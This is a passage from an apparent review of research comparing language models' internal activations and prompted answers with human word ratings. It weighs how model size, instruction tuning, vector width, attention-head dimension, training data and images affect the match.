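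The researchers describe the best scores as human-level because individual people agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time. A model could in principle match the majority every time, so 82 per cent is a typical person's score rather than the highest possible score. The models were also poor at reflecting how divided people were. The correlation between how clearly a model's activations favoured one word and how strongly people agreed was below .4, and it was no higher for larger models.

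Instruction tuning seemed to matter more than size. The Qwen models scored .66 or .67 before tuning and .78 to .80 after it, and Minitron-4B rose from .59 to .78. The Llama models gained only .01 or .02. However, the tuned models processed each word inside a chat template, while the untuned models processed it alone. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that even uninformative context improves activations, so the template may explain some of the gain. The four untuned Qwen models had almost identical scores despite their very different sizes, which would make sense if the lack of context limited them all to a similar degree. Running the untuned models with the same template would show how much of the gain comes from the template.

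The best layer varied between models. In OpenELM-1.1B the score rose almost steadily until the last third of the model, while in the untuned Gemma 2 2B it peaked twice. Scores generally rose until fairly late in the model, as expected from the late peaks that Tikhomirova and Wulff found for words without context.

### Why the findings on size conflict

The results in *Cat, Rat, Meow* for activations and answers help explain why other studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hong and colleagues compared prompted ratings from five models and found that the models they ranked as larger gave more human-like ratings on every dimension except emotion and animacy. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared activations and found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama matched human scales slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter one. Kozlowski and colleagues also found similar structure in the token embeddings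 of small and large Gemma models. Larger models may be better at answering rating questions without having more human-like activations.

Two results don't fit this explanation well. Turton and colleagues used activations, yet the larger version of each of their four models predicted Binder and colleagues' attributes better than the smaller version did. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used answers but found that size mattered little.

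Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a list of 128 objects such as *lion* and *banjo*. They used the answers to calculate a 30-number vector for each object, then compared the arrangement of these vectors with one derived from 4.7 million human judgments. Instruction tuning and the dimension of the attention heads were among the best predictors of a close match. An attention head is the part of a layer that selects which other tokens to draw information from, and its dimension is the length of the vectors it compares. The match depended little on the number of parameters or on whether a model was trained on images.

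These are correlations across models, and a model's properties tend to be correlated with each other. If larger models usually have larger attention heads, an effect of model size may appear in a statistical analysis as an effect of head size. The two studies also compare models differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* shows the effect of model size most clearly within families, while differences between families could hide it in a mixed set of 77 models.

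The main comparisons are as follows.

| Comparison | Effect of greater size | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Turton and colleagues: activations, two sizes of each model | slightly better | number of layers, vector width |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline: activations, two Llama models | slightly worse | model release, layer chosen, vector width |
| *Cat, Rat, Meow*: activations within families | little change | number of layers, vector width |
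| *Cat, Rat, Meow*: answers within families | much better | number of layers, vector width |
| Hong and colleagues: answers from five models | better on most dimensions | training data, company, release date |
| Studdiford and colleagues: answers from 77 models | little change | most properties, separated statistically |

**Vector width** could explain why Turton and colleagues found that larger models' activations matched human ratings better. BERT Base has 768 numbers per vector and BERT Large has 1,024, so a fitted readout has more inputs in the larger model. Projection and cosines have no fitted weights, so they don't benefit in this way, and the studies that used them found little or no gain from model size. But width can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's vectors grew by the same amount and its mean *R*² rose only from .615 to .616. Researchers could test the effect of width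 by fitting the readout to 768 randomly chosen coordinates of BERT Large.

Attention-head dimension can't explain why the larger models scored higher in Turton and colleagues' comparison, because it is 64 in both versions of every model they tested (768 divided by 12 heads, and 1,024 divided by 16). The larger models' advantage was also small. With random sentences, BERT Large scored .012 above BERT Base, while choosing sentences that fitted the rated sense raised BERT Base's score by .051. A researcher with limited resources would gain more from choosing well-matched sentences than from using a larger model.

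The effect of **training data** is harder to separate from that of size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used 67 models without instruction tuning to avoid differences in tuning. Larger models generally did better at finding the word for a definition. Those with more parameters and training data also tended to arrange concepts more like Llama 3 70B did. But the study combines parameters and data in a single measure of complexity, and this comparison is with another model, not with people. Qwen2-0.5B was an exception, ranking fairly high on complexity but matching Llama's arrangement poorly. Since it has only half a billion parameters, its rank must come from a large amount of training text, which suggests that more text can't always make up for a small model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that the text's quality could also be responsible.

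In the study by Tikhomirova and Wulff, every decoder has more than twenty times as many parameters as any encoder, and the two types were also trained differently. Differences in how well they match human ratings may therefore come from size or training instead of architecture.

**Images** made little difference to overall similarity in the study by Studdiford and colleagues. Similarly, in Bavaresco and Fernández's controlled comparison, adding captioned images to a BERT-based model's training did not improve the match. Images may still matter for particular dimensions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's activations to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of 68 per cent set by agreement between people. Errors were most common where people had relied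 on colour or texture. So a large model trained on text still matched people less well on visual properties, although the people had judged pictures while the model had only definitions.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these comparisons use models that are now old or small. *Machine individuality*, by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), tested ten newer open models with 14 to 235 billion parameters, including Qwen3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3.1. The models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 norms, five of them sensory. Averaged over the norms, their correlations with human ratings ranged from .48 to .67. Models far larger than those in *Cat, Rat, Meow* can therefore still match human ratings only moderately.

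Part of the shortfall comes from how researchers collect the models' ratings. For every model and every norm, averaging five answers sampled with some randomness matched human ratings better than using the model's single most likely answer. The average gain was .032, which is larger than some of the differences that other studies attribute to model size.

Kriegmair and Wulff also measured how much models' ratings of particular words differ, apart from some models giving higher ratings overall. These differences accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in ratings on average, with 5 per cent for valence and 34 per cent for gender association. Because individual models differ this much, comparing one small model with one large one is a weak test of the effect of size, especially for gender association.

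Size is also harder to define for some newer models, which use only part of their network for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so a study could reasonably rank it as either larger or smaller than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of model size on a family released in 2026. Such a test could compare several sizes from one family, all trained on the same data and given the same sentences. Choosing the layer on one set of words and testing it on another would remove the advantage of having more layers, and reducing all vectors to the same number of dimensions would remove the advantage of width.
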